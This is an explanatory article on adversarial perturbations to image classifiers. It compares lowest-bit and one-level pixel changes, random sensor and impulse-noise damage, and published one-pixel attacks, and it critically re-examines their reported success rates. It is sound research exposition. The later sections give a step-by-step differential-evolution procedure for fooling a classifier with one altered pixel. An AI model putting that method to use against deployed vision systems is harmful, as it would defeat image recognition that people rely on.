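# Few-pixel and lowest-bit changes to images, and why they alter what classifiers decide

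## How digital images are stored and how a change to one is measured

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat", "school bus" or the digit 7, from a fixed list. Its answer can change even when the picture barely does. Researchers have changed the answers of accurate classifiers by replacing a single pixel, or by shifting every colour value in a picture by an amount that viewers normally miss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that small changes could do this to image classifiers. A picture altered in this way is usually called an adversarial example.

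A few-pixel change alters a small number of pixels by any amount, so it can turn a brown pixel bright green. A lowest-bit change can affect every pixel, but it moves each colour value by only the smallest step the file can record. Comparing the two requires some technical terms, some of which researchers use rather loosely.

### Pixels, channel values and bits

A colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), the standard for the common PNG file format, uses "channel" for all the numbers of one colour and "sample" for a single number. Researchers who work on classifiers more often call a sample a "channel value". A pixel is black when its three values are all zero and white when they are all at their maximum. PNG allows from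 1 to 16 bits per channel value, but eight is usual, which gives values from 0 to 255 and about 16.8 million possible colours for a pixel.

The eight bits of a channel value are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. For example, 100 is 01100100 in binary, because 64 + 32 + 4 = 100. Inverting the leftmost bit changes the channel value by 128, half the range, while inverting the rightmost bit, called the lowest-order or least significant bit, changes it by 1.

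### Lowest-bit flips and one-level changes

The exact rule for a lowest-bit flip comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files. *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (Powell, 2020) states that a flip raises an even value by 1 and lowers an odd value by 1. The values therefore form fixed pairs, so 100 can only flip to 101, and 101 only to 100. A flip also never takes a value outside the 0 to 255 range, because 0 becomes 1 and 255 becomes 254.

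A one-level change is less restricted than a lowest-bit change. It can either raise or lower a channel value by 1, and it may alter several bits. Going from 100 to 99 alters three bits, and going from 127 to 128 alters all eight, from 01111111 to 10000000.

Steganographers distinguish between flipping a value's last bit and moving the value up or down because flips are easier to detect. Filling an image with a hidden message by flipping bits evens out the counts within each pair of values, so the image ends up with about as many 100s as 101s, and a detector can look for that. Powell notes that a rival technique, which moves values up or down at random until the last bit fits the message, leaves no such obvious trace.

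Papers on classifiers often treat a one-level change and a lowest-bit flip as the same thing. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020), which attacks programs that tell synthetic pictures from real ones, caps every change at 1/255 of the full range and describes the result as flipping at most the lowest-order bit. But that cap also lets 127 become 128, which changes all eight bits. The difference matters to an attacker because a flip can move a given value in only one direction. If lowering a value of 100 would push the classifier towards a mistake, a flip doesn't help, because it raises the value to 101. If the helpful direction is unrelated to whether a value is odd or even, an attacker restricted to flips has to leave about half of the channel values alone. Every flip is a one-level change, so any attack that succeeds with flips also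 succeeds with one-level changes, but the reverse is not always true.

(Flipping bits in a model's stored weights is a different problem, since it alters the classifier and leaves the image as it was.)

### What the network receives

A preprocessing step usually rescales the integers in an image file before a network receives them. The simplest method divides by 255, so that black is 0, full intensity is 1 and one level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Other scales are also used. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found that one widely used network receives the scaled value minus 0.5 in one toolkit and twice the scaled value minus 1 in another, while other networks receive the raw integer minus an average over the training images. A one-level change has size 1/255, 2/255 or 1 in these three schemes, so the size of a change is hard to interpret without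 knowing the scale. Sizes are commonly reported on the 0–1 scale.

An attack that works on rescaled pixel values can compute changes too small for an image file to store. For example, it may set a value to 0.3931, which corresponds to 100.24 on the integer scale. The file stores 100, so if the original value was also 100, the change is lost. Carlini and Farid had this problem when their attack with the smallest changes stopped working after they saved the image as a PNG.

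Researchers disagree somewhat about how much rounding matters. Carlini and Wagner had judged from digit images that it only slightly degrades an attack. Bu and colleagues then tested 20 published tools and found that 14 had fewer successes after the results were converted back into integer images. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack (the symbol is explained below) fell from 100% to 10% on a large photograph classifier. The photograph tests used only 100 images and default settings, so the exact percentages are rough, but chance in sampling the images would not explain so large a drop. Changing pixels by whole levels or replacing them with legal colours avoids the problem, because the new values are integers from the start.

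### Scores, margin and gradient

For each image, the network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest softmax value.

The margin says how safely the right class wins:

margin = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

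Suppose a classifier gives a cat picture scores of 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "fox". The margin of "cat" over "dog" is 0.9, and softmax gives "cat" about 69%. The classifier errs when the margin is negative, so an attacker has to reduce the margin by more than 0.9. How easy that is also depends on how fast the margin changes as the image changes.

The gradient has one entry for each channel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes as that value rises. If an entry is −2 on the 0–1 scale, raising the channel value by one level should lower the margin by about 2/255, or 0.008. The difference between the changed image and the original is called the perturbation. Multiplying each entry by the change in its channel value and adding the results gives a predicted margin change for the whole perturbation.

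The prediction is only good for small steps, and replacing a pixel can move each of its three channel values by as much as 1, the entire scale. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts the gap between the predicted and true change in the margin at no more than λ/2 times the squared length of the step, where λ is a bound on how fast the gradient at that pixel can change. For a colour pixel, the squared length can reach 3 when the pixel is replaced, but it is at most 3/255² when each channel changes by at most one level, which makes the limit 65,025 times smaller. The gradient may therefore be a decent guide to small changes in a pixel but a poor guide to replacing it, and attacks on a few pixels need more than the gradient methods that work for tiny changes.

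### Random damage, deliberate search and what the attacker knows

A random perturbation is drawn without regard to the model, much like noise from a cheap sensor. An adversarial perturbation is chosen, by a person or a search program, to make the model err. A 32 by 32 colour image allows about 17 billion different single-pixel replacements (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours). If we try a thousand at random and none does harm, we learn that harmful ones are not common, but very little about whether any exist.

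An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. Targeted attacks are harder. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual division by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs. Some authors use "black-box" more strictly. Carlini and Farid assumed that the attacker could not query the target, so they trained their own classifier, attacked it, and used the altered images on the target.

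Researchers usually report results as robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. If a model gets 940 of 1,000 images right and an attack then breaks 500 of those, the robust accuracy is 44%. This figure depends on the attack as well as the model, since a better search might break more images. According to Carlini and Wagner, attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a mathematical proof. A certificate is such a proof for a given image, showing that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's decision.

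### Three sizes of a change

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections, which *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) calls the most popular for this kind of test. MNIST contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits. *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (2024) gives their size as 28 by 28 pixels. Each pixel has a single value, so an image has 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, which makes 1,024 pixels and 3,072 channel values. ImageNet contains photographs of many sizes, sorted into 1,000 classes for the standard task. Researchers commonly crop or shrink them to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 50,176 pixels and 150,528 channel values.

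A perturbation can be treated as a list of numbers, mostly zeros if only a few pixels changed. Its ℓ0 size is the number of nonzero entries. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest entry, ignoring sign. A pixel budget, written *k*, is an ℓ0-type limit that allows the attacker to change at most *k* pixels, each to any valid colour. A one-level limit is an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 and does not restrict how many pixels change.

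The ℓ0 size of a change can count either pixels or channel values, and papers differ in which they use. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once however many of its three colour values changed. Cinà and colleagues count channel values, as do Carlini and Farid, for whom changing one pixel from black to white has an ℓ0 size of 3. Heshmati and colleagues favour counting pixels, arguing that an image is a two-dimensional array and the pixel is its natural unit. An attack that alters 24 channel values may change anywhere from 8 to 24 pixels, so its ℓ0 size is not directly comparable with that of an attack reported as altering 24 pixels.

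Different measures of a change's size can also give very different results. In a 224 by 224 colour image, turning one pixel from black to white changes three channel values from 0 to 1, which gives a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every channel value by one level, or 1/255, gives a length of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.52.

| Change | Pixels changed | Channel values changed | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
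|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Every channel value by one level | 50,176 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.0039 |

The two changes have similar Euclidean lengths, but one is a visible dot and the other is normally invisible, though experiments are needed to show how reliably people miss it. Attacks differ in the same way. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) describes ℓ0 methods as making large changes to single pixels that the naked eye can see, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ methods as spreading tiny changes over all pixels. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three measures, say that none matches human perception perfectly and decline to pick a best one.

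The near-tie in the example depends on the size of the image. For a square colour image with sides of *s* pixels, changing every channel value by one level has an ℓ2 size of √3 × *s*/255. This equals the ℓ2 size of changing one pixel from black to white, 1.73, when the image is 255 by 255, but is only 0.22 at CIFAR-10's 32 by 32. A limit on the number of changed pixels also isn't equivalent across datasets with different image sizes, because one pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.002% of a 224 by 224 photograph.

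## What random damage to pixels and low bits does

Some image damage has nothing to do with the classifier. Camera sensors develop faulty pixels, electronic noise slightly shifts colour values, and transmission errors corrupt individual values. Researchers imitate these faults by damaging images at random and counting how often a classifier still gets the right answer.

### Faulty camera pixels

Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) simulated three sensor faults in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, partly because earlier attack research had found that even randomly chosen pixels fooled classifiers fairly often. A dead pixel has no power and comes out black. A hot pixel carries excess charge and looks too bright, so they set all its channel values to the maximum. A stuck pixel shows a wrong colour, so they gave it a random one.

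Researchers trained one network on clean MNIST digits and another on clean CIFAR-10 images, then altered one to five randomly placed pixels in the test images. They ran 25 trials for each setting and averaged the accuracy. In the worst case, hot pixels lowered accuracy by roughly 6% for the CIFAR-10 network and roughly 45% for the MNIST network. Stuck pixels lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by about 30%, and dead pixels had almost no effect on it.

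Cavey and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentage points or relative falls, but their other numbers suggest percentage points. Blurring the CIFAR-10 pictures cut accuracy from 86.9% to 31%, which they call a 55% decrease. That is a fall of about 56 points, or 64% in relative terms. So hot pixels lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 86.9% to about 81%, and MNIST accuracy from 97.4% to roughly 52%.

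Five pixels are about 0.6% of an MNIST image and 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the amount of damage can't explain the gap between the two datasets. Cavey and colleagues attribute it to the backgrounds. Most of an MNIST image is black, so a dead pixel usually changes nothing, while a hot pixel adds a white dot as bright as the pen strokes. CIFAR-10 images are more varied, so an odd pixel stands out less. This explanation seems plausible, but the two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background.

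Training on damaged images recovered most of the lost accuracy. When Cavey and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on pictures with two stuck pixels, its average accuracy with two faulty pixels stayed above 86% for all three kinds of fault. But training on dead pixels made the network up to 4 points less accurate on hot ones.

### Impulse noise in ImageNet-C

Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, sets randomly chosen values in an image to the minimum or maximum. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities. Impulse noise is one of the 15, included partly because bit errors can cause it.

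The amounts are in the benchmark's code, and YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy. The code passes each image to a noise function from the image library scikit-image. The library's documentation, in a copy on Farmonaut, describes the amount as the proportion of "image pixels" to replace. This is a little misleading for colour images, because the function makes a separate random draw for each of a pixel's three channel values. If it replaces a fraction *q* of the channel values, the fraction of pixels with at least one replaced value is 1 − (1 − *q*)³.

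| Severity | Channel values replaced, 224 by 224 photograph | Pixels affected | Channel values replaced, 32 by 32 picture | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | about 4,400 (9%) | 1% | about 30 (3%) |
| 2 | 6% | about 8,500 (17%) | 2% | about 60 (6%) |
| 3 | 9% | about 12,400 (25%) | 3% | about 90 (9%) |
| 4 | 17% | about 21,500 (43%) | 5% | about 150 (14%) |
| 5 | 27% | about 30,700 (61%) | 7% | about 200 (20%) |

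Even the mildest setting affects thousands of pixels in a photograph. ImageNet-C therefore tests much heavier damage than a few faulty pixels.

The networks of the time did badly. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean photographs and, averaged over the five severities, 92.3% of those with impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich report other networks' errors as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a design from 2015, scored 83, which works out at an error rate of about 77%, against 23.9% on clean photographs. Its error rate rose by slightly more than AlexNet's did, so its better accuracy on clean photographs had not made it any less sensitive to this noise. (The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a small part of the damage may come from compression.)

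Later training methods helped. Hendrycks (2021) lists an impulse-noise score of 63, or an error rate of about 58%, for a ResNet-50 first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms shows a best ResNet-50 score of 53.6 averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, compared with 76.7 for the original network. These scores are historical and are not estimates for current models.

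*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) tests how little noisy training data a small ResNet needs to cope with noise, using CIFAR-10 pictures with salt-and-pepper noise at densities of 5%, 10% and 20%. The share of noisy training pictures ranged from none to all, with ten training runs for each noise level. Networks trained only on clean pictures had a high test loss, the penalty score for wrong or unsure answers, on a fully noisy test set. Making 10% of the training pictures noisy brought most of the improvement, and larger shares added little. The loss on clean pictures generally rose with the share of noisy ones, especially at the highest density.

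This agrees with what Cavey and colleagues found for faulty pixels. Much of the harm from random damage seems to come from its unfamiliarity, and training on a modest number of examples removes much of that harm. But both studies tested networks on the same general kind of damage they had trained on, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions for this reason.

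### Random noise of a few levels

The other kind of change moves every channel value by a tiny amount. The closest random baseline is in *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019), which studies networks that store their internal values with fewer bits and also tests ordinary networks for comparison. Lin, Gan and Han added random noise, drawn evenly from −2 to +2 levels, to every channel value, then repeated this with limits of 8 and 16 levels.

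They then ran deliberate attacks under the same limits. One, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every channel value by the full limit in the direction that should increase the network's error. Another, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8% of clean pictures correctly.

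| Largest change per channel value | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy after one gradient step | Accuracy after repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 95% | 59% | 56% |
| 8 levels | 91% | 39% | 1% |
| 16 levels | 77% | 29% | 0% |

Random noise of up to two levels did not measurably reduce accuracy. The table gives whole percentages, so rounding could hide a loss of up to 0.3 points, or about 30 of the 10,000 test pictures. On photographs of house numbers, a similar network kept 96% accuracy with random noise of up to 16 levels, but repeated gradient steps of up to 8 levels reduced its accuracy to 5%.

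The comparison slightly favors the one-step attack, which moves almost every value by the full 2 levels, while a random draw between −2 and +2 usually falls well short of that limit. The attack's perturbation is therefore about 1.7 times as large in Euclidean length. But this difference can't explain the gap in accuracy. Random noise of up to 8 levels is more than twice as long as any perturbation of up to 2 levels, yet it left accuracy at 91%, compared with 56% to 59% after the smaller, chosen changes. The direction of the change matters much more than its length, because random increases and decreases mostly cancel in their effect on the margin, whereas an attacker can make them add up.

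The attack figures for two levels may also overstate the network's robustness. Lin and colleagues used a rule that allowed the repeated attack only two steps at this limit. On the house numbers, accuracy was 77% under the repeated attack and 74% under the single-step attack, which suggests that two steps were too few. A longer search might well have caused the network to misclassify more images.

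This test doesn't isolate the effect of a one-level change or a lowest-bit flip. If we rounded the two-level noise to whole levels, about a quarter of the channel values would stay the same, half would move by one level and a quarter by two. Replacing every value's lowest bit with a random bit would be milder, since it would move about half of the values by one level and leave the rest unchanged. I would be surprised if that did more harm to the same network, but I am inferring this from a related test.

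Small random changes can still alter a classifier's decision. For a companion benchmark called ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich added what they call minute Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and counted how often a network's first choice changed. AlexNet's changed about 24% of the time and ResNet-50's about 14%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the result from Lin and colleagues, because they include switches from one wrong answer to another. ImageNet also has far more classes than CIFAR-10, many of them similar, and Gaussian noise has no fixed limit, so it changes a few pixel values much more than the rest.

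### Average reliability and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish between average-case and worst-case robustness. For a fixed set of allowed changes, we can write the two as:

average-case accuracy = chance of a correct answer on a random image after a random change

worst-case accuracy = share of images that stay correct under every allowed change

Unlike worst-case accuracy, average-case accuracy depends on how likely each change is. It is the more useful number for a manufacturer worried about ageing sensors or a noisy radio link, provided that the simulated faults resemble the real ones. However, it is very little help in predicting how the network will perform against an attacker.

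Lin and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and one trained on attacked pictures. Both scored 91% with random noise of up to 8 levels, so that test showed no difference between them. Under repeated gradient steps with the same limit, the ordinary network fell to 1% and the other to 43%.

A defence can also make a network more reliable on average without protecting it from deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already shown how to bypass. It still made a network's answers change 41% less often under everyday disturbances such as noise, blur and snow.

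An average error rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread across pictures. Suppose random hot pixels reduce accuracy by 6 points. The same 6% of pictures might fail wherever the pixels land, or every picture might fail for about 6% of the possible placements. A camera maker would see the same error rate either way, but in the second case an attacker who could choose the placement could make the classifier get every picture wrong.

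Rare failures are harder still to find at random. If a fraction *p* of the possible changes to an image cause an error, the chance that *n* independent random trials include at least one of them is:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one pixel choice in a million makes a classifier fail on an image, a thousand random trials have a 0.1% chance of finding it. A million trials have a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3 million. Testing each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images this thoroughly would take about 30 billion classifications.

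Even at a rate of one in a million, about 17,000 of the 17 billion possible single-pixel replacements in a CIFAR-10 picture would fool the classifier.

Cavey and colleagues ran 25 trials, enough to estimate an average over a whole test set but not to learn much about any one picture. With 25 draws, a failure has to affect about 11% of the possible choices for us to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For one hot pixel, we could check all 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 picture, but five hot pixels can occupy about 9.3 trillion different sets of positions, far too many to check one by one.

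## The one-pixel experiments

A program that learns from its failed attempts can find pixel changes that alter a classifier's decision in far fewer tries than checking every possible set of pixels. Researchers first cut the number of altered pixels to about 30, then tested whether one was enough. They used small or old networks, so their success rates don't estimate how often current models fail.

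### The saliency-map method

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out to fool a network while leaving most of the image alone. Their attack is white-box and begins with what they call the forward derivative, a table with one row per class and one column per input value. Each entry gives the rate at which a class's output changes as that input value rises. (Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian matrix.)

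The program uses this table to build a saliency map, which ranks the input values by how useful they are to the attacker. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 7 as a 3. A pixel ranks high if raising its value would increase the output for "3" and lower the combined output for the other digits. The program alters the highest-ranked pixels, recomputes the map for the altered image and repeats until the network classifies the image as a 3.

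Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with LeNet, an early network for reading handwriting. The attack made LeNet output the chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. Each altered image took less than a second to make. People still read the digits correctly, but they may have noticed the changes, because altering 4% of the pixels can leave obvious specks. Later researchers gave this as one reason for trying to change fewer pixels.

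### One pixel picked at random

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, tested whether changing a single pixel would make a network misclassify an image. In their first test, they picked a pixel at random, altered it strongly, checked the network's answer and then started again from the original image. They made half as many attempts as the image had pixels, or 512 for a CIFAR-10 image. They called a pixel "critical" if altering it this way caused an error.

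The networks received normalised images, in which bright values are generally positive and dark ones negative. The program replaced each of the pixel's channel values with a number of fixed size, *p*, and kept the original sign. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried 1, 5, 10 and 100 for *p*. Even a *p* of 1 sometimes changed the label, and in their examples a car was classified as a "truck" and a cat as a "dog". With *p* at 100, almost 80% of the pixels tried in CIFAR-10 pictures were critical.

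The 80% figure is not good evidence about real pictures. A normalised value of 100 is almost certainly far brighter than pure white, or far darker than pure black, so an image file couldn't store it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledge that some of their changes went outside the valid range and treat this as a shortcoming to fix.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found fewer critical pixels in MNIST digits than in CIFAR-10 pictures, and suggest that this is because most of a digit image is background. The hot-pixel tests by Cavey and colleagues hurt the MNIST network more, probably because they changed pixels by a different rule. A hot pixel turns black background white, whereas Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's program kept the sign of each value, so it could make a black pixel "blacker than black" but never white.

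Changing a single pixel also had less effect in larger images, so for ImageNet photographs the program altered sets of 50 random pixels at once, about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image. It tried up to 5,000 sets per photograph. Larger values of *p* again made harmful sets more common.

To keep colours within the valid range, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan then replaced guessing with a local search. The program first tests a random tenth of the pixels, one at a time, and measures how much each change lowers the probability of the correct class. It alters the five most effective pixels and keeps those changes. Each later round tests only pixels near the five just altered, for up to 150 rounds in total. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's error rate from 16.5% to 97.9%, changing about 33 pixels per fooled image.

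The search used no gradients, but the pixels it chose partly overlapped with those a gradient would have highlighted. On ImageNet, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan ranked pixels with an earlier kind of saliency map, which measures how strongly each pixel influences the correct class. The top 10% of pixels contained more than 23% of those their search chose, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

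So changing one pixel could fool a network if the new colour was outside the valid range, and changing about 30 pixels could do it with valid colours. Nobody had yet measured how often changing one pixel to a valid colour was enough.

### How differential evolution finds a pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, describe each candidate one-pixel change with five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and the red, green and blue values of its new colour. To test a candidate, the program makes that change to the original picture and runs the network on the result. A three-pixel attack works the same way, with 15 numbers per candidate.

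They searched with differential evolution, a general method for improving a population of guesses. It needs only the probabilities that the network outputs, so it also works on models that have no usable gradient. For a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 picture, a candidate's score is the probability of the wrong class that the attacker wants. The search goes as follows:

1. The program draws 400 candidates. It picks positions evenly across the image and colour values from a bell curve centred on 128.
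2. For each candidate, called the parent, it picks three members of the population at random and combines them into a child: child = first + 0.5 × (second − third).
3. It runs the network on the picture with the child's pixel. The child takes the parent's place if it scores higher, and otherwise the parent stays.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations, and stops early if the wanted class passes 50%.

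This example follows one parent through one generation, using made-up numbers. The picture shows a cat, and the attacker wants the classifier to answer "dog".

| Candidate | Across | Down | Red | Green | Blue | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 20 | 9 | 40 | 200 | 90 | 12% |
| First | 12 | 18 | 230 | 60 | 30 | not needed |
| Second | 22 | 10 | 180 | 140 | 250 | not needed |
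| Third | 16 | 14 | 120 | 200 | 210 | not needed |
| Child | 15 | 16 | 255 | 30 | 50 | 31% |

The second candidate minus the third is 6 across, −4 down, 60 red, −60 green and 40 blue. Half of that is 3, −2, 30, −30 and 20. Adding this to the first candidate gives a child with values of 15, 16, 260, 30 and 50. A red value of 260 isn't possible, so the program lowers it to 255. The child's reddish pixel raises "dog" to 31%, compared with the parent's 12%, so the child replaces the parent. If the child had scored 8%, the program would have discarded it.

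The child competes only with its own parent, not with the whole population. This stops all 400 candidates from crowding around the first pixel that does fairly well, when the picture may have several promising spots. The search also adjusts its step size automatically, because the steps depend on the differences between candidates. The candidates start far apart, so the early steps are large, and the steps become finer as the candidates gather around a good pixel.

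(The formula printed by Su and colleagues adds the second and third candidates, where the standard method subtracts them. The plus sign is probably a misprint. With a plus, a child's numbers would on average be twice as large as those of the candidates it came from, and the search would soon run off the edge of the picture.)

Each generation of the attack's search takes 400 runs of the network, so a full search for one target class takes about 40,000 runs, and trying all nine wrong classes could take 360,000. Successful searches on CIFAR-10 took between 12,400 and 20,000 runs on average, depending on the network, far fewer than the 17 billion possible single-pixel replacements.

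### The headline results

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG16. The three designs date from 2014 or earlier, and the networks classified 85% to 88% of unaltered pictures correctly. The best-known results come from a version of CIFAR-10 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Su and colleagues later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where it worked much less often.

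| Network | Kaggle: one given wrong class | Kaggle: at least one other class | Kaggle: random pixels instead of a search | Original test set: any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 19.82% | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

On the Kaggle pictures, changing one pixel could move an average of 68.36% of images to at least one other class. (Some sources give 67.97%, but the three rates in the table average 68.36%.) The networks gave the new class an average probability of about 73%, so many of the new classifications were not near-ties.

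On average, the attack changed each colour channel of the pixel by 123 to 145 levels, around half the full range. The altered pixel may be easy to spot, but it wouldn't stop anyone from recognising the animal.

Some mistakes were much easier to cause than others. A network often misclassified cats as dogs but rarely as cars, which suggests the attack mostly pushes pictures into classes it already treats as similar. But Su and colleagues show one picture of a dog that the all-convolutional network assigned to each of the nine other classes, with close to 100% confidence, depending on which pixel they changed and how.

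Allowing changes to three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%. The results list the five-pixel rate, 86.34%, under a different network, Network in Network, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether two extra pixels made a difference.

The comparison with random pixels is probably the most informative part of the Kaggle test, because it separates two networks on which the full attack had similar success rates. For each picture, a program tried random colours at random positions and counted a success if any of them changed the network's answer. This worked on almost half of the pictures for the all-convolutional network, but on only 15.57% for VGG16. Harmful pixels were therefore common enough to find by chance for the first network, but rarer for VGG16, where the search made a bigger difference.

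It isn't clear how many random attempts each picture got. Su and colleagues describe 100 attempts per picture but also say that both methods used the same number of evaluations, 80,000. For an even chance of success, about 0.7% of all single-pixel replacements would have to work if there were 100 attempts, but only about one in 115,000 if there were 80,000.

### Why the original test set gave lower rates

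Su and colleagues treated each network's prediction as the correct label, probably because Kaggle doesn't publish the labels of its competition's test pictures. As a result, their Kaggle sample included pictures that the network had already misclassified, so a "success" there means only that the network's prediction changed. Some of the changes may have corrected a wrong prediction.

On the original test set, they attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the success rates fell to between 22.60% and 35.20%. These figures better show how often one pixel could make these networks err, because each success changed a correct classification to a wrong one.

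Pictures that the networks had already misclassified can't explain the whole drop. Suppose the all-convolutional network got 13% of the Kaggle pictures wrong, in line with its reported accuracy, and the attack changed its answer on all of them. The attack would still have succeeded on 64% of the correctly classified pictures, compared with 22.60% on the original set. Su and colleagues' explanation is that the Kaggle pictures contain more noise, which would leave the networks less sure of their answers and the margins smaller. They also made small changes to two of the networks between the experiments, so the images weren't the only difference.

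The attack had two versions on the original set. One aimed at any wrong answer and used 500 pictures per network. The other used 300 pictures and aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with a smaller population and fewer generations. The two versions fooled similar shares of pictures: 22.60% and 22.67% for the all-convolutional network, 35.20% and 32.00% for Network in Network, and 31.40% and 30.33% for VGG16. Attempts to reach one particular wrong class succeeded far less often, only 3.56% to 6.00% of the time.

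The rates for the original set also fit the stated sample sizes, but those for the Kaggle set don't. For example, 35.20% of 500 pictures in the original set is exactly 176, but 68.71% of 500 in the Kaggle set is 343.55, which isn't a whole number. The Kaggle sample may have been a different size than stated, or the rate may be an average over several runs. The mismatch is another reason to put more weight on the original set, though it doesn't mean the Kaggle result is wrong.

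When Su and colleagues compared their one-pixel attack with others, its success rates were 35.20% and 31.40%. They conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but only their Kaggle results support "most". They kept the search fairly short and expected a longer one to succeed on more images, so their rates are best read as minimums for those networks and samples.

### The ImageNet result and its low confidence

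Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, the 2012 network, on ImageNet photographs resized to 227 by 227 pixels. They kept the same search settings even though there were 50 times as many positions to search. They changed the goal to lowering the probability of the correct class, without aiming for any particular wrong class, and stopped the search once that probability fell below 5%.

An early version of the paper reports success on 41.22% of ImageNet photographs, and the final version reports 16.04%. The early experiment used 600 photographs from the validation set, and the later one used 150 from the test set. With samples of these sizes, chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large gap. The main success rates for the CIFAR-10 networks are the same in both versions, although the early version doesn't identify the pictures as Kaggle's.

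Image preparation may account for some of the difference. In the final version, Su and colleagues describe converting the JPEG photographs to PNG before resizing them. They warn that preparing the images differently could change both AlexNet's accuracy and the success rate, but they don't test by how much. The later figure is the one to cite, but it comes from only 150 photographs, and sampling error alone gives it a plausible range of roughly 11% to 23%.

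AlexNet's new answers had low probabilities. The winning wrong class averaged 22.91% in the final version and 5.52% in the early one. The attack's goal makes low values likely, because once the correct class has fallen below 5%, a wrong class can win with a probability only slightly higher than that. AlexNet was also a weak classifier by later standards, with an accuracy of 57.26% on unaltered photographs. The experiment shows that one pixel can sometimes change an uncertain decision about a large photograph. It is much weaker evidence that one pixel can make a network choose a wrong class with high confidence, as happened with the dog picture.

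### How one pixel's effect spreads through a network

Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier proposed that networks are fragile because many tiny changes, spread over the whole image, add up to a large change in the output. Su and colleagues argue that this build-up may not be necessary, since changing one pixel was enough. But the change to that pixel was large, around half its range in each channel. Their experiment therefore shows a second way to fool a network and does not refute the explanation for the first.

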